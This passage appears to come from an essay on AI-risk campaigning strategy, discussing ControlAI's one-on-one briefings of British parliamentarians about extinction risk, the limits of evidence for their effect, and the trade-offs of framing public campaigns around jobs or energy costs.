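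Warnings of extinction have worked better in private meetings with politicians. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (2026) describes the work of ControlAI, a campaign group that began contacting British parliamentarians in December 2024. Its staff brief them one at a time about extinction risk and then ask them to publicly support binding regulation. More than a hundred have backed its call for safety measures. There was no comparison group of parliamentarians who heard about jobs instead, and those who agreed to a meeting may have been sympathetic already. Still, many acted after hearing about extinction risk, perhaps because ControlAI gave them a specific task within their power.

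Campaigners might do better with the general public by talking first about jobs, children or electricity bills. But this risks recruiting people who want something other than stopping unsafe AI. Someone angry about job losses may want retraining or a tax on automation, and someone who joined because of an electricity bill may leave once the company agrees to pay it.
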